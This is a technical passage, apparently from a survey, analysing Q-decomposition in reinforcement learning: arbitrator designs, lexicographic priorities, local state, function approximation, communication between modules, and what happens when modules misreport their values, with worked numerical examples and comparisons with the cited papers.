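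Arbi-Q also gives up global optimality, because the agent can only take an action that some module prefers. Like the designs in which modules only recommend actions, it can miss the action with the highest total value if no module ranks that action first. This can happen even if the arbitrator's reward is exactly the sum of the component rewards. A single learner with the arbitrator's reward can choose any action. Arbi-Q is therefore most useful for combining existing modules whose scales nobody can reconcile, and of little use to a designer who starts with one reward and splits it up.

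Simpkins and Isbell make two theoretical claims for Arbi-Q that are too strong. They write that, by Arrow's theorem, the other properties still hold once the arbitrator counts as a dictator. The theorem shows only that the properties cannot all hold together, so giving up one doesn't guarantee the rest. They also write that Arbi-Q inherits the convergence properties of Sarsa. This is true if the modules finish learning first, which they mention as an option. While the modules are still learning, picking the same module can lead to different actions at different times, so the arbitrator's problem isn't the fixed Markov decision process that the convergence theorem assumes.

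### Strict priorities

Sometimes a designer doesn't want an exchange rate. For example, a robot should first avoid obstacles, however much time it could save by hitting one, and only then try to reach its destination quickly. Such an objective is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

A large weight on the more important module can sometimes achieve this, but the right weight depends on the gaps between values. Suppose that module 1 has priority and that any action within 1 of its best value is good enough. The table shows the modules' values in one state.

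| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Plain sum | Sum with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 100 | 100 | $-\infty$ |
| straight on | 9.5 | 8 | 17.5 | 8 |

Module 1 rules out going right, and module 2 gives straight on a higher value than left, so the agent should go straight on. But the plain sum is highest for right. Multiplying module 1's values by anything between about 9.7 and 16 would make the agent go straight on. A smaller weight makes it go right, and a larger one makes it go left. A state with different gaps between action values would need different weights.

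The method of Rietz and colleagues, prioritized soft Q-decomposition, replaces the values of the more important modules before adding. For each module $i$ except the last, let $c_i(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ of the module's best value in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The summed value is

$$Q_\succ(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is taken to be $-\infty$. An acceptable action therefore keeps the last module's value, as in the right-hand column of the table, while a forbidden action has a value of $-\infty$ whatever the last module's value is. The arbitrator picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q_\succ}$, so forbidden actions have probability 0.

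The terms $\ln c_i$ also serve as transformed component rewards, so the priorities take the form of a sum. Unlike ordinary rewards, they aren't available before learning starts, because $c_i$ depends on module $i$'s values. The algorithm therefore trains the modules in order of priority, and each new module learns with only the actions that the earlier ones allow. Rietz and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, this learning converges to the optimal values for the restricted action set. Among the allowed actions, every term but the last is 0, so the sum amounts to one ordinary reward with a constraint on the actions.

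The scale of module 1's rewards, unlike module 2's, still affects which actions are allowed, because the tolerance is in module 1's unit. If a programmer multiplies module 1's rewards by 10 and leaves the tolerance at 1, going straight on falls 5 short of the best value and becomes forbidden. The tolerance also applies separately in every state, so small losses can accumulate. If module 1's values are those of its own best policy, an agent that gives up $\varepsilon$ at every step loses $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is ten times the tolerance at a discount factor of 0.9.

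### Team rewards with diminishing returns

Contributions can also overlap. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams such as drones whose shared reward is the number of distinct objects they observe. If drone 1 sees three objects, drone 2 sees two, and one object is in view of both, the team's reward is 4. Rewarding each drone for everything it sees would give a total of 5, because the shared object would count twice.

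Such a reward is submodular, which means that adding a drone to a larger team never helps more than adding it to a smaller team that the larger one contains. If $f(A)$ is the reward for a set $A$ of drones in given positions, and $B$ contains all of $A$ and perhaps more, then for any further drone $x$

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

Chen and colleagues put the drones in a fixed order and credit each one with its marginal contribution, the amount by which it raises the reward of those before it:

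$$\Delta r_i = f(\{1,\dots,i\}) - f(\{1,\dots,i-1\})$$

When these contributions are summed, the intermediate terms cancel and only the full team's reward remains. In the example, drone 1 contributes 3 and drone 2 contributes 1, for a total of 4. In the reverse order, each drone contributes 2, and the total is again 4. Each drone's credit depends on the order, but the component rewards add up in any order, as required. For a fixed joint policy, the drones' component values then add up too.

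Once the values are summed, the arbitrator must still find the action that maximises the sum. For a single agent, this means comparing a handful of actions, but ten drones with five moves each have $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, joint actions. Chen and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for a single time step, so probably no method can always find the best joint action in a reasonable time for large teams.

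They therefore choose the drones' policies one after another, each to maximise its own marginal contribution given the earlier ones. This guarantees at least half the optimal return if the transition probabilities are known, but the result can be suboptimal. Suppose drone 1 can observe either a field with ten objects or one with nine, and drone 2 can only reach the field with ten. Drone 1 takes the field with ten, drone 2 adds nothing, and the team sees 10 objects. If drone 1 had taken the other field, the team would have seen 19. Drone 1's marginal contribution doesn't account for how its choice reduces what drone 2 can add, whereas an arbitrator that compared the summed values of all joint actions would have accounted for it.

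## Analysis of the second assumption: every module sees the full state

A module may need to see more of the state than its reward depends on. A component value is the module's expected reward under the arbitrator's policy, and the arbitrator's later actions depend on what all the modules see. For example, if a module receives a reward when a robot reaches its charger, the reward depends only on where the robot and the charger are, but other variables can still determine whether the robot will go to the charger.

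### A hazard that only one module sees

Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.6 for module A, or walk to a junction. At the junction it can go on, which gives module A a reward of 1, or turn back and get nothing. Half of all episodes have a hazard beyond the junction, in which case going on also gives module B a reward of −5. Module B sees from the start whether there is a hazard, while module A sees only the agent's location. Rewards are not discounted.

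At the junction the arbitrator chooses correctly. The modules' values for going on sum to 1 without the hazard and −4 with it, so the agent goes on in the first case and turns back in the second. The error arises one step earlier. Module A has a single table entry for walking, and walking leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its Sarsa value settles at 0.5. Module B's value for walking is 0 in both cases, because the agent never runs into the hazard.

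| Situation | Action at the start | Module A | Module B | Learned sum | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hazard | take 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| no hazard | walk | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| hazard | take 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| hazard | walk | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent therefore always takes the 0.6. The best policy takes it only when there is a hazard and walks otherwise, which earns 0.8 on average. If module A saw the full state, it would learn separate values of 1 and 0 for walking, and the agent would find this policy. More training doesn't help, because 0.5 is the correct average of those two values. Giving module A the arbitrator's chosen action doesn't help either, because the agent is already at the junction by the time module A receives the choice to turn back.

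Local Q-learning does even worse here. Module A's value for walking would be 1 in every episode, so the agent would always walk, turn back half the time, and earn 0.5 on average.

*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) describes the same effect in a design that divides a task into subroutines instead of sources of reward. A taxi is approaching a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast one with cliffs. Heavy traffic triggers a toll at the end of the trip but doesn't slow the taxi down. Traffic is still relevant to the driving subroutine, because if it builds up before the fork, it becomes worth risking the fast road to avoid the toll. The current traffic therefore helps predict when the taxi will arrive and whether it will fall off a cliff. The paper adds that ignoring traffic would probably do little harm in this example, but that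 such shortcuts generally make the values systematically too low.

The problem also arises outside Q-decomposition. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) considers tasks whose state is a list of variables, with rewards that each depend on only a few of them. The value function still comes to depend on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) adds that even trivial tasks of this kind may have value functions without any such simple structure. In Q-decomposition, variables can also influence a reward indirectly through the arbitrator.

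### What a module with local state learns

Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out what a learner with a partial view converges to under a fixed policy $\pi$. They study teams in which each agent has its own state and action. Adapted to two modules that share one action, their result is that module A learns as if its local state $s_A$ and the next action followed the probabilities

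$$\bar P_A(s_A',a' \mid s_A,a) = \sum_{s_B} \mu(s_B \mid s_A,a)\; P_\pi(s_A',a' \mid s_A,s_B,a)$$

Here $s_B$ is the part of the state that module A doesn't see. The weight $\mu(s_B \mid s_A,a)$ is the fraction of the time that the hidden part was $s_B$ when the agent took action $a$ in local state $s_A$. For walking to the junction, both weights are one half.

Chen and Peng also prove that such local values add up exactly to the team's value, whatever the local rewards, if and only if the team's transition probabilities are a weighted sum of cases in which the agents move independently. The weights must add up to 1, but some may be negative. For example, suppose a ride-hailing company tosses a coin to decide which of two drivers takes each order. The drivers are not independent, since only one of them gets the order, but their local values still add up exactly. If the company sends the nearer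 driver instead, each driver's chance of getting an order depends on where the other is, and the values generally no longer add up.

For other cases, Chen and Peng bound the error. Let $E$ be the distance between the team's transition probabilities and the nearest ones that meet the condition, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the agents' rewards are at most $r_A$ and $r_B$ in size, no summed value is off by more than

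$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $E = 0.01$, the bound is 7.2 in a task where no value can exceed 20, so it is informative only when $E$ is tiny. The results are better for large teams under an index policy, which ranks agents by a number computed from each one's own state and activates those at the top. The total error then grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so the error per agent shrinks as the team grows. With only two or three modules, errors can't be relied on to average out in this way.

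These results concern a fixed policy. In Q-decomposition the policy depends on the modules' values, and the weights $\mu$ depend on the policy, so the averages can keep changing. Suppose module B in the junction example also receives 0.3 for walking when there is a hazard. The best policy is still to walk only when there is no hazard. The table lists all four policies at the start, assuming the arbitrator explores rarely and equally often in both situations.

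| Choice with hazard | Choice without hazard | Module A's value for walking | Change the arbitrator then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| take 0.6 | take 0.6 | 0.5 | walk with hazard, for a sum of 0.8 |
| walk | take 0.6 | about 0 | take 0.6 with hazard, as walking has a sum of about 0.3 |
| walk | walk | 0.5 | take 0.6 without hazard, as walking has a sum of 0.5 |
| take 0.6 | walk | about 1 | walk with hazard, for a sum of about 1.3 |

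Each policy produces values that lead the arbitrator to choose a different policy, so the agent never settles on one. Module A's estimate stays near 0.3, the value at which the arbitrator's choice in the hazard case changes. This supports the warning by Laroche and colleagues that on-policy modules with local state are not guaranteed to converge. They criticise Sprague and Ballard for not addressing this problem. In their own experiments, however, Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

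### The savings come from local state

Designers accept these risks because local tables are much smaller. In the bunny world of Simpkins and Isbell, each module sees the bunny and one other object, so it has 625 states instead of 15,625. Adding a second wolf would increase the number of full states to 390,625, but the designer would only have to add another module with 625 states.

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use local modules to model how people walk through a virtual room with targets and obstacles. All obstacles share one value function, so a new obstacle needs no further learning. They also compare how much computation the full state and the modules require under value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every state. One pass takes a number of steps proportional to $|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$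 and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With the bunny's four actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is about 977 million for the full state and 3.1 million for the two modules together.

According to Zhang and colleagues, adding the local values assumes that the objects change independently, but independence isn't enough to make on-policy values correct. In the junction example, module A's value is wrong even though the hazard affects neither the agent's movement nor module A's reward. Zhang and colleagues can compute each value from local state because they assume that the agent heads straight for the object, which gives an object at distance $d$ the value $r\gamma^d$. But assuming that the agent heads straight for each object means assuming that each module is in control, as local Q-learning does.

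*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* combines the same two simplifications, since its learners are trained separately and each sees only one entity to avoid. If such an agent performs badly, the partial view and the assumption of control are both possible causes.

Local Q-learning works with local state because each module is trained as if it were in control. It needs to predict only its own next choice, which it can do from its local state. An on-policy module has to predict the arbitrator's choice, which depends on what the other modules observe. Using on-policy modules to avoid the illusion of control therefore makes it harder to keep tables small.

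With full-state tables, where the guarantee of global optimality holds, decomposition saves neither memory nor experience. In the bunny world, a single learner's table has 62,500 entries, while two full-state modules need 125,000. The modules need just as much experience because the sum of their values changes exactly as a single learner's values would. Decomposition still provides a separate value for each reward, which can help explain the agent's choices.

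Local state also usually makes the modules' learning rates differ under the $1/n$ rule, which gives full-state modules equal rates. In the bunny world, the food module updates the same entry wherever the wolf is, and the wolf module updates the same entry wherever the food is, so their update counts for the current step usually differ. A designer could set one common rate at each step, but the modules' updates would still not add up to those of a single full-state table, because each update also changes the summed values for states that the agent isn't in.

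### Two disagreements about the 2003 designs

Russell and Zimdars claim in their abstract that "in some cases" the modules can express their values with much smaller state and action spaces. Laroche and colleagues, however, call the 2003 work limited because it doesn't allow modules to train on local state. Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. A module's exact value under the joint policy is a function of the full state, but sometimes certain variables don't affect it. A smaller table can then hold the same values, and the optimality proof still applies. Laroche and colleagues are right that the guarantee doesn't cover the more common practice of giving each module only the part of the state its reward depends on, but their description leaves out the cases in which a smaller table is exact.

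The other disagreement is about GM-Sarsa, Sprague and Ballard's algorithm. GM stands for "greatest mass", meaning that the algorithm picks the action with the highest summed value. Simpkins and Isbell write that Q-decomposition is equivalent to GM-Sarsa. The two share an arbitrator and an update rule, and they are the same algorithm if every module sees the full state. But Sprague and Ballard let modules see only part of the state and claim only approximate solutions, so Q-decomposition's guarantee of global optimality doesn't carry over to GM-Sarsa when modules have partial state.

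Simpkins and Isbell cite the 2003 result for modules with comparable reward scales, but that result also assumes that every module sees the full state, and their modules see only part of the bunny world. The food module assigns the same value to a step towards the food whether or not the wolf is about to force a detour. Comparable reward scales don't correct this, so the 2003 result doesn't guarantee that their agent is optimal.

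### When a smaller table loses nothing

A module's local state is sufficient under a given joint policy if two conditions hold. The local state $s_j$ and the action must determine the module's expected reward. They must also determine the probabilities of its next local state and of the arbitrator's next action:

$$P_\pi(s_j',a' \mid s,a) = P_\pi(s_j',a' \mid s_j,a)$$

The module can then predict all its future rewards without the rest of the state, so its component value depends only on $s_j$ and $a$.

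The junction meets these conditions if the hazard is milder. In this version, going on past the hazard gives module B a reward of −0.5 instead of −5, and module B again receives nothing for walking. When there is a hazard, the modules' values sum to 0.5 for going on and 0 for turning back, so the agent goes on whether or not there is a hazard. Module A can therefore learn from the location alone that its value for walking is 1. Module B's value for walking is −0.5 with the hazard and 0 without it, so the summed value of walking is 0.5 with the hazard and 1 without it. The agent takes the safe 0.6 when there is a hazard and walks when there is none, which earns the optimal 0.8 on average. The hazard still affects the agent's choice at the start, but not its choices after it walks. If the penalty were larger than module A's payoff of 1, the agent would turn back at the hazard, and module A's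 view would no longer be sufficient.

In the earlier example of a state with three features, a module that used only one feature needed ten states instead of 1,000. This works only if that feature also predicts the arbitrator's later actions, at least as far as they affect the module's rewards. Similarly, a module can merge two actions only if they have the same effect on its reward and on everything it needs to predict later rewards.

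If the conditions hold under the optimal joint policy, small tables can store that policy's component values. But the conditions may fail under the policies the arbitrator follows earlier in learning, and the convergence proof for full tables doesn't show that learning with small tables will get beyond those policies. The random policy discussed earlier avoids this problem because no hidden variable affects its next action. Its values still add up correctly with local state, provided each module's local state is Markov.

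A module's values can also be inexact without changing the arbitrator's choice. Marthi and colleagues call this additive irrelevance. If $Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s)$, the second term is the same for every action, so the arbitrator can leave it out. One of their examples is a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects the driver's future income, but the driver doesn't need to consider it when choosing a road.

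Small changes to a task can remove this property. In one version of the taxi task, traffic changes only after the taxi serves a passenger, regardless of which one. The choice of passenger can't affect future tolls, so the taxi can ignore them. In the next version, traffic changes at every time step. Traffic can change more during a longer trip, so future tolls depend on which passenger the taxi chooses.

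*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* lists five properties that allow a subtask to ignore large parts of the state, and proves that learning still converges, but to a weaker optimum. Each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask, without regard to the task it belongs to. Marthi and colleagues trained a learner of this kind on a taxi task with 15,552 states. Its policy was slightly suboptimal because it too often took generous passengers to remote places, from which the next trip is harder.

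In large teams, a partial view can be nearly sufficient if influence fades with distance, as it does in the networks of agents that Zohar and colleagues study. Computing an agent's value from only the agents within $\kappa$ links gives an error of at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, where $c$ and $\rho < 1$ describe how strong the influence is and how fast it fades. For $\rho = 0.5$, each additional link halves the bound. The bound is of little use for modules inside a single agent, because they share one action and so are all direct neighbours.

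### Function approximation

Large tasks often need function approximation, in which a module computes its values from features of the state instead of storing one for every state. In the linear case $Q_j(s,a) = w_j \cdot \phi_j(s,a)$, where $\phi_j$ is module $j$'s list of features and $w_j$ a list of weights to learn. A table over local state is a special case, with one feature for each pair of local state and action. After each step, module $j$'s error is

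$$\delta_j = r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)$$

The designer can update each module on its own error or update all of them on the error of the sum:

$$\text{own error:}\quad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,\delta_j\,\phi_j \qquad\qquad \text{error of the sum:}\quad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\Big(\sum_k \delta_k\Big)\phi_j$$

If all modules use the same features, the own-error updates add up to the update of a single learner with those features. But the convergence theorem for Sarsa doesn't apply, because it assumes a separate table entry for every state and action.

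If the modules use different features, they no longer even match a single learner. In the earlier example, module 1's value was 1.7 too low and module 2's was 0.8 too high, so the sum was 0.9 too low. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and in the current state one of module 1's features and three of module 2's are 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, updating each module on its own error raises module 1's value by 0.17 and lowers module 2's by 0.24. The sum falls by 0.07, although it was already too low. Updating both modules on the error of the sum instead raises the sum by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 4 = 0.36$.

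The two methods can also settle on different values. In the original junction example, with its penalty of 5, modules that learn from their own errors reach values for walking that sum to 0.5 in both situations. If the modules instead learn from the error of the sum, starting from zero with the same learning rate, they reach the following values for walking.

| Situation | Module A | Module B | Sum |
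|---|---|---|---|
| no hazard | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| hazard | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The sums are now correct and the agent earns the optimal 0.8. Module A still sees only the location, but module B sees the whole state and makes up for what module A misses. Chen and Peng also give an example in which jointly learned local functions add up exactly even though the transitions don't meet their condition.

But the component values no longer predict what each module will receive. Module B's value for walking towards the hazard is −1/3, although the agent would turn back and module B would receive nothing. A user who asked why the agent doesn't walk would therefore get a misleading answer. The modules also have to train together, because each update uses the error in the summed value.

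Joint training can't always make up for modules seeing only part of the state. Suppose an action is worth 1 if a feature that only module A sees equals a feature that only module B sees, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best approximation from summing two local values is 0.5 in every case.

When joint and separate training both fit the exact returns of one fixed policy by least squares, joint training never gives a larger error in the sum, because it could always choose the separately trained values. Sarsa doesn't guarantee this advantage, because its targets depend on the modules' own estimates. Zohar and colleagues also argue that separate rewards give clearer feedback. A coach who criticises the whole team when one footballer loses the ball leaves the other players wondering what they did wrong.

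The two kinds of training were compared in a small one-step game, using a method that restricts which values the modules can represent. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The first reward is the number of agents that choose 1. The second is 2 if both choose 0, and 1 otherwise.

| Choices | True total | Learned from separate errors | Learned from the error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.97 |
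| one 0, one 1 | 2 | about 2.2 | about 2.0 |
| both 1 | 3 | 3.20 | 2.99 |

Under the restriction, every component value must rise with the same scores for the agents' choices. The first reward rises when an agent switches to 1, but the second never rises and sometimes falls. With separate training, the method learned the first reward almost correctly and gave the second a value of about 1.25 everywhere, its average over the four outcomes. The total never falls when an agent switches to 1, so training on the error of the sum could fit it closely. Both kinds of training correctly rank the outcome where both agents choose 1 highest. But after separate training, an agent that first had to choose between this game and a guaranteed 3.1 would wrongly choose the game, because it would expect 3.20 when the game is worth 3.

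## Analysis of the third assumption: modules are told the chosen action

An on-policy module needs the agent's next action as input, and only the arbitrator chooses that action. The optimality proof assumes that the modules' values reach the arbitrator, that the arbitrator's choice reaches the modules, and that both messages are correct.

### What each update rule needs

The rules discussed so far use either the module's own favourite action, the action the agent takes next, or the action with the highest sum. Expected Sarsa instead averages the module's values over the arbitrator's action probabilities $\pi(b \mid s')$:

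$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_j(s,a) + \eta\Big[r_j + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,Q_j(s',b)\Big]$$

The same probabilities multiply every module's values, so these updates also sum to the update of a single learner. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024) use a multi-step version of this rule with one full-state table per reward component, and choose actions using the sum of the tables' values.

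To compare the rules, take the corridor with rewards of 1 and 0.6 and suppose the tables already hold the values of the optimal policy. The agent has just moved up from cell 2 to cell 1, where module 2's values are 0.6 for going up and 0 for going down. The arbitrator's greedy action is down, but 20% of the time it picks one of the two actions at random, so the agent goes up with probability 0.1.

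| Rule | What the module needs to know about the next choice | Module 2's target |
|---|---|---|
| Local Q-learning | nothing | 0.54 |
| Sarsa | the next action taken | 0 after down, 0.54 after up |
| Expected Sarsa | the probability of each action | 0.054 |
| Arbitrator-greedy update | the action with the highest summed value | 0 |

Sarsa's target averages 0.054 over many visits, the same as the Expected Sarsa target. Expected Sarsa removes the fluctuation that comes from the arbitrator's random choices, but the arbitrator has to send more information. With this kind of exploration, the modules can work out all the probabilities from the greedy action and the exploration rate.

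All four rules also need the action the agent has just taken, because it determines which table entry to update. Suppose module 2 favours going up from cell 3, but the arbitrator goes down and the episode ends. If module 2 updated its value for going up, it would learn that going up ends the episode without a reward. In Sarsa, one message per step is enough, because the next action in one update is the action just taken in the following update. The arbitrator-greedy update needs a second message whenever the agent explores.

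Sarsa modules differ from Q-learning modules because Sarsa uses the arbitrator's choice in the update target. Simpkins and Isbell write that Sarsa modules do better because the agent's action is communicated to them, but this is only part of the explanation, since by their description every module observes the action taken, whichever rule it uses.

### Modules that guess the choice

Suppose a designer runs Sarsa in every module but doesn't pass on the arbitrator's choice. Each module fills the gap with the action it recommended itself, $a'_j = \arg\max_b Q_j(s',b)$. The value in its target is then

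$$Q_j(s', a'_j) = \max_b Q_j(s',b)$$

which is exactly the Q-learning target. The modules are now local Q-learners, even though the program calls the rule Sarsa. In the two-goal example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, their values for waiting would return to 0.9 and 0.72, and the agent would wait forever.

Even a module that sees the full state can't calculate the arbitrator's choice, because the choice also depends on the other modules' tables. The module could estimate the choice by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and use the resulting frequencies in Expected Sarsa. These frequencies would lag behind the arbitrator's policy whenever it changed.

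### Stored actions go stale

Agents that use neural networks usually keep a memory of past steps and train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. A stored step contains the state, the action, the component rewards and the next state. For Sarsa, it would be natural to store the next action as well.

Most of this record stays valid when the policy changes, because the rewards and the next state depend only on the state and the action taken there. The exception is the next action, which an earlier version of the arbitrator chose.

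In the corridor, suppose the arbitrator used to go up from cell 1 and now goes down. The correct targets for moving up from cell 2 are 0.729 for module 1 and 0 for module 2. A record with the old action gives 0 and 0.54. If half the records contain the old action, the modules learn averages of about 0.365 and 0.27, which sum to about 0.635. An agent that could either move to cell 1 or take an immediate reward of 0.7 would wrongly take the reward.

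If the values are otherwise correct, this error can only make the sum too low, unlike the illusion of control. All the modules use the same outdated action, so their targets sum to the value of an action the agent could take.

How quickly a stored action becomes outdated depends on how often the greedy action changes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this on Atari games for DQN, a widely used method that learns action values with a neural network. A single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Over a training run of ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changed about a million times. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

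Most of these changes don't reflect improvement. Schaul and colleagues still found changes in about 5% of states per update after performance had levelled off. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that they arise when training on a small batch of states unexpectedly changes the network's outputs for other states. A table doesn't have this problem, since each update changes only one entry.

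Schaul and colleagues studied agents with a single reward, but an arbitrator that sums neural network outputs is probably affected too. They found fewer changes of action where the gap between the best and second-best action was larger, which suggests that many changes involve actions of similar value. Such a change barely affects the summed target but can greatly affect a component's target, as in the earlier example of two almost equal sums. Stale actions are therefore a bigger problem for a designer who wants to read the component values than for one who only needs the sum.

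Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by not storing the next action. When the agent replays a step, every module evaluates the stored next state again, the arbitrator adds the values, and all modules use the action with the highest sum. For Sarsa, the arbitrator instead draws a new action from its current exploring policy. In their experience, this works as well as or better than ordinary Sarsa, which learns only from the agent's current path.

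Their modules compute both the sums and the targets from an older copy of the networks, which the agent replaces from time to time. The action may therefore be slightly out of date, but it is always the best one according to the values in the target. Adding up the targets still gives the maximum of the sum, as the optimality proof requires.

Recomputing one action is enough only for one-step updates. A multi-step target includes several later rewards, which depend on all the actions the agent took in between. If an old policy chose those actions, the rewards reflect that policy instead of the current one. Ramesh and colleagues' method uses multi-step targets, but it can avoid this problem by updating the tables while the agent acts, without storing old steps.

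### Counting the messages

With three modules and four actions, the modules send the arbitrator twelve values at each step, and the arbitrator sends one action index back to all of them. If the modules only recommended actions, they would send three indices. The extra information lets the arbitrator find compromises, such as going straight on in the earlier example.

Adding a constant to all of a module's values doesn't change the arbitrator's choice, so each module could report only how much better or worse each of the other actions is than the first. That would take nine numbers instead of ten.

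Replay multiplies the number of values the modules must report. A batch of 32 stored steps, the size used in one of the agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, requires $32 \times 12 = 384$ values for a single update. Local Q-learning needs none of these reports for training, although the arbitrator still needs values to choose actions. Inside one computer, the communication overhead is small in either case.

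The communication load becomes serious when an action combines several choices. If an agent controls five robot bodies with four possible moves each, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint actions. Each module must report a value for each joint action, so three modules send 3,072 values per step. With ten bodies, each module would have to report more than a million values. The arbitrator's message to the modules stays short because it contains only one move per body.

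A module can report fewer values if they depend on only some of the bodies. Suppose the five bodies stand in a line and there are four modules, one for each neighbouring pair. Each module then reports 16 values, for a total of 64. The arbitrator can find the exact maximum by examining 64 pairs of moves instead of all 1,024 joint actions. For each move of body 2, it finds the best move of body 1 and records the resulting value. It then adds these values to those reported by the module for bodies 2 and 3, finds the best move of body 2 for each move of body 3, and continues along the line.

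However, the component *values* must have this structure, not just the rewards. If body 5's move now affects where body 1 will be later, the values for the module covering bodies 1 and 2 depend on that move too. The same difficulty arises with local state.

### False values sent to the arbitrator

The optimality theorem also assumes that the modules report the values they have learned. In the earlier example, the agent has two goals, worth 1 to module 1 and 0.8 to module 2. If module 2 reports 8 for its goal instead of 0.8, the arbitrator compares 1 with 8 and takes goal 2. The total return then falls from 1 to 0.8, while module 2's own return rises from 0 to 0.8.

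On-policy learning doesn't correct this. Sarsa gives the modules accurate values for whatever the arbitrator does, even when a false report influences its choices. Module 1 correctly learns that waiting is worth 0 to it, since the agent will take goal 2 next. Module 2's table still contains the correct 0.8, and only its report is wrong.

Ordinary modules don't learn to exaggerate their values, because no part of the algorithm searches for reports that would bring a module more reward. But their reports can still contain errors. Fatemi and Tavakoli describe splitting a reward that ranges from 0 to 100 into three channels with weights of 1, 10 and 100. They warn that even a small error in a heavily weighted channel can overshadow the others. An error of 0.02 in the third channel changes the sum by 2, which is more than the largest reward in the first channel.

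An arbitrator with access to the component rewards could detect some false reports. If the values are correct, the Sarsa error $r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)$ averages 0 over many visits. Module 2's report for goal 2 gives an error of $0.8 - 8 = -7.2$ every time. The arbitrator can check only the actions the agent takes, so it may miss a module that reports too low a value for an action.

Deliberate exaggeration is likely if the designer trains the reports themselves to maximise each module's own reward. Module 2 would then learn to report a value above 1, module 1 would learn to report more than module 2, and both reports would end up near the highest value allowed.

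Simpkins and Isbell list independence among the properties of an ideal arbitrator. It requires that a third action not affect the choice between two others, and they write that it prevents a module from changing the outcome by "dishonestly reporting its own preference ordering". That claim is too optimistic for an arbitrator that adds values, as module 2's false report shows. Their algorithm, Arbi-Q, protects better against misreporting because it ignores the size of a module's values. A module can still recommend a bad action, but the arbitrator then learns to follow that module less often.

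*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses penalties to discourage exaggerated bids. Each objective has its own policy, which proposes an action and makes a bid. The highest bidder controls the agent for a fixed number of steps. The penalty is $\rho$ times the policy's bid. In one version it applies only to the winner, and in the other to every bidder.

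Let $G_i$ be the control gain of policy $i$, its expected return if it wins minus its expected return if it loses. When only the winner is penalized, a policy that wins with bid $b_i$ has a net gain of $G_i - \rho b_i$. In the two-goal example, the gains are 1 for policy 1 and 0.8 for policy 2. With $\rho = 0.1$, a winning bid of 9 would give policy 2 a penalty of 0.9, which exceeds its gain of 0.8. Policy 1 can win with a bid of 8 and keep a net gain of 0.2.

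Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the largest gain wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, where each policy makes a definite bid and none can do better by changing only its own. The proof requires that bids be whole numbers, that the largest gain exceed the next by more than $\rho$, and that the maximum bid be high enough that its penalty exceeds every gain.

The paper describes the result as truthful bidding, but the theorem is about which bidder wins. In the example, bids of 8 and 7 form an equilibrium, although bids in proportion to the gains would be 10 and 8.

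When every bidder pays, the guarantee is weaker. If there are at least three policies and no ties among the top gains, the policy with the largest gain $G_1$ wins with probability $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_2$ is the second largest gain. For gains of 1, 0.8 and a smaller third value, this probability is only 60%.

Shabadi and Mallik tested both versions in a simulated task in which a robot feeds moving cats before they disappear. Without penalties, all the policies overbid and performance suffered, while very large penalties discouraged bidding altogether. The score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The version that penalizes every bidder scored 72.5, and the other scored 49.4. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to which version performs better.

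Even with perfect bidding, an auction doesn't maximise the summed value. Suppose one cat in a corner has a control gain of 1, and three cats in the opposite corner have gains of 0.6 each. The single cat wins the auction, although the robot could secure a total gain of 1.8 by going to the other three. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting policies express the urgency of a group.

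Penalties don't solve the problem of scale either. If a programmer multiplies module 2's rewards by 10, the module's control gain really is 8 in its own unit, so it wins even when it reports that gain accurately.

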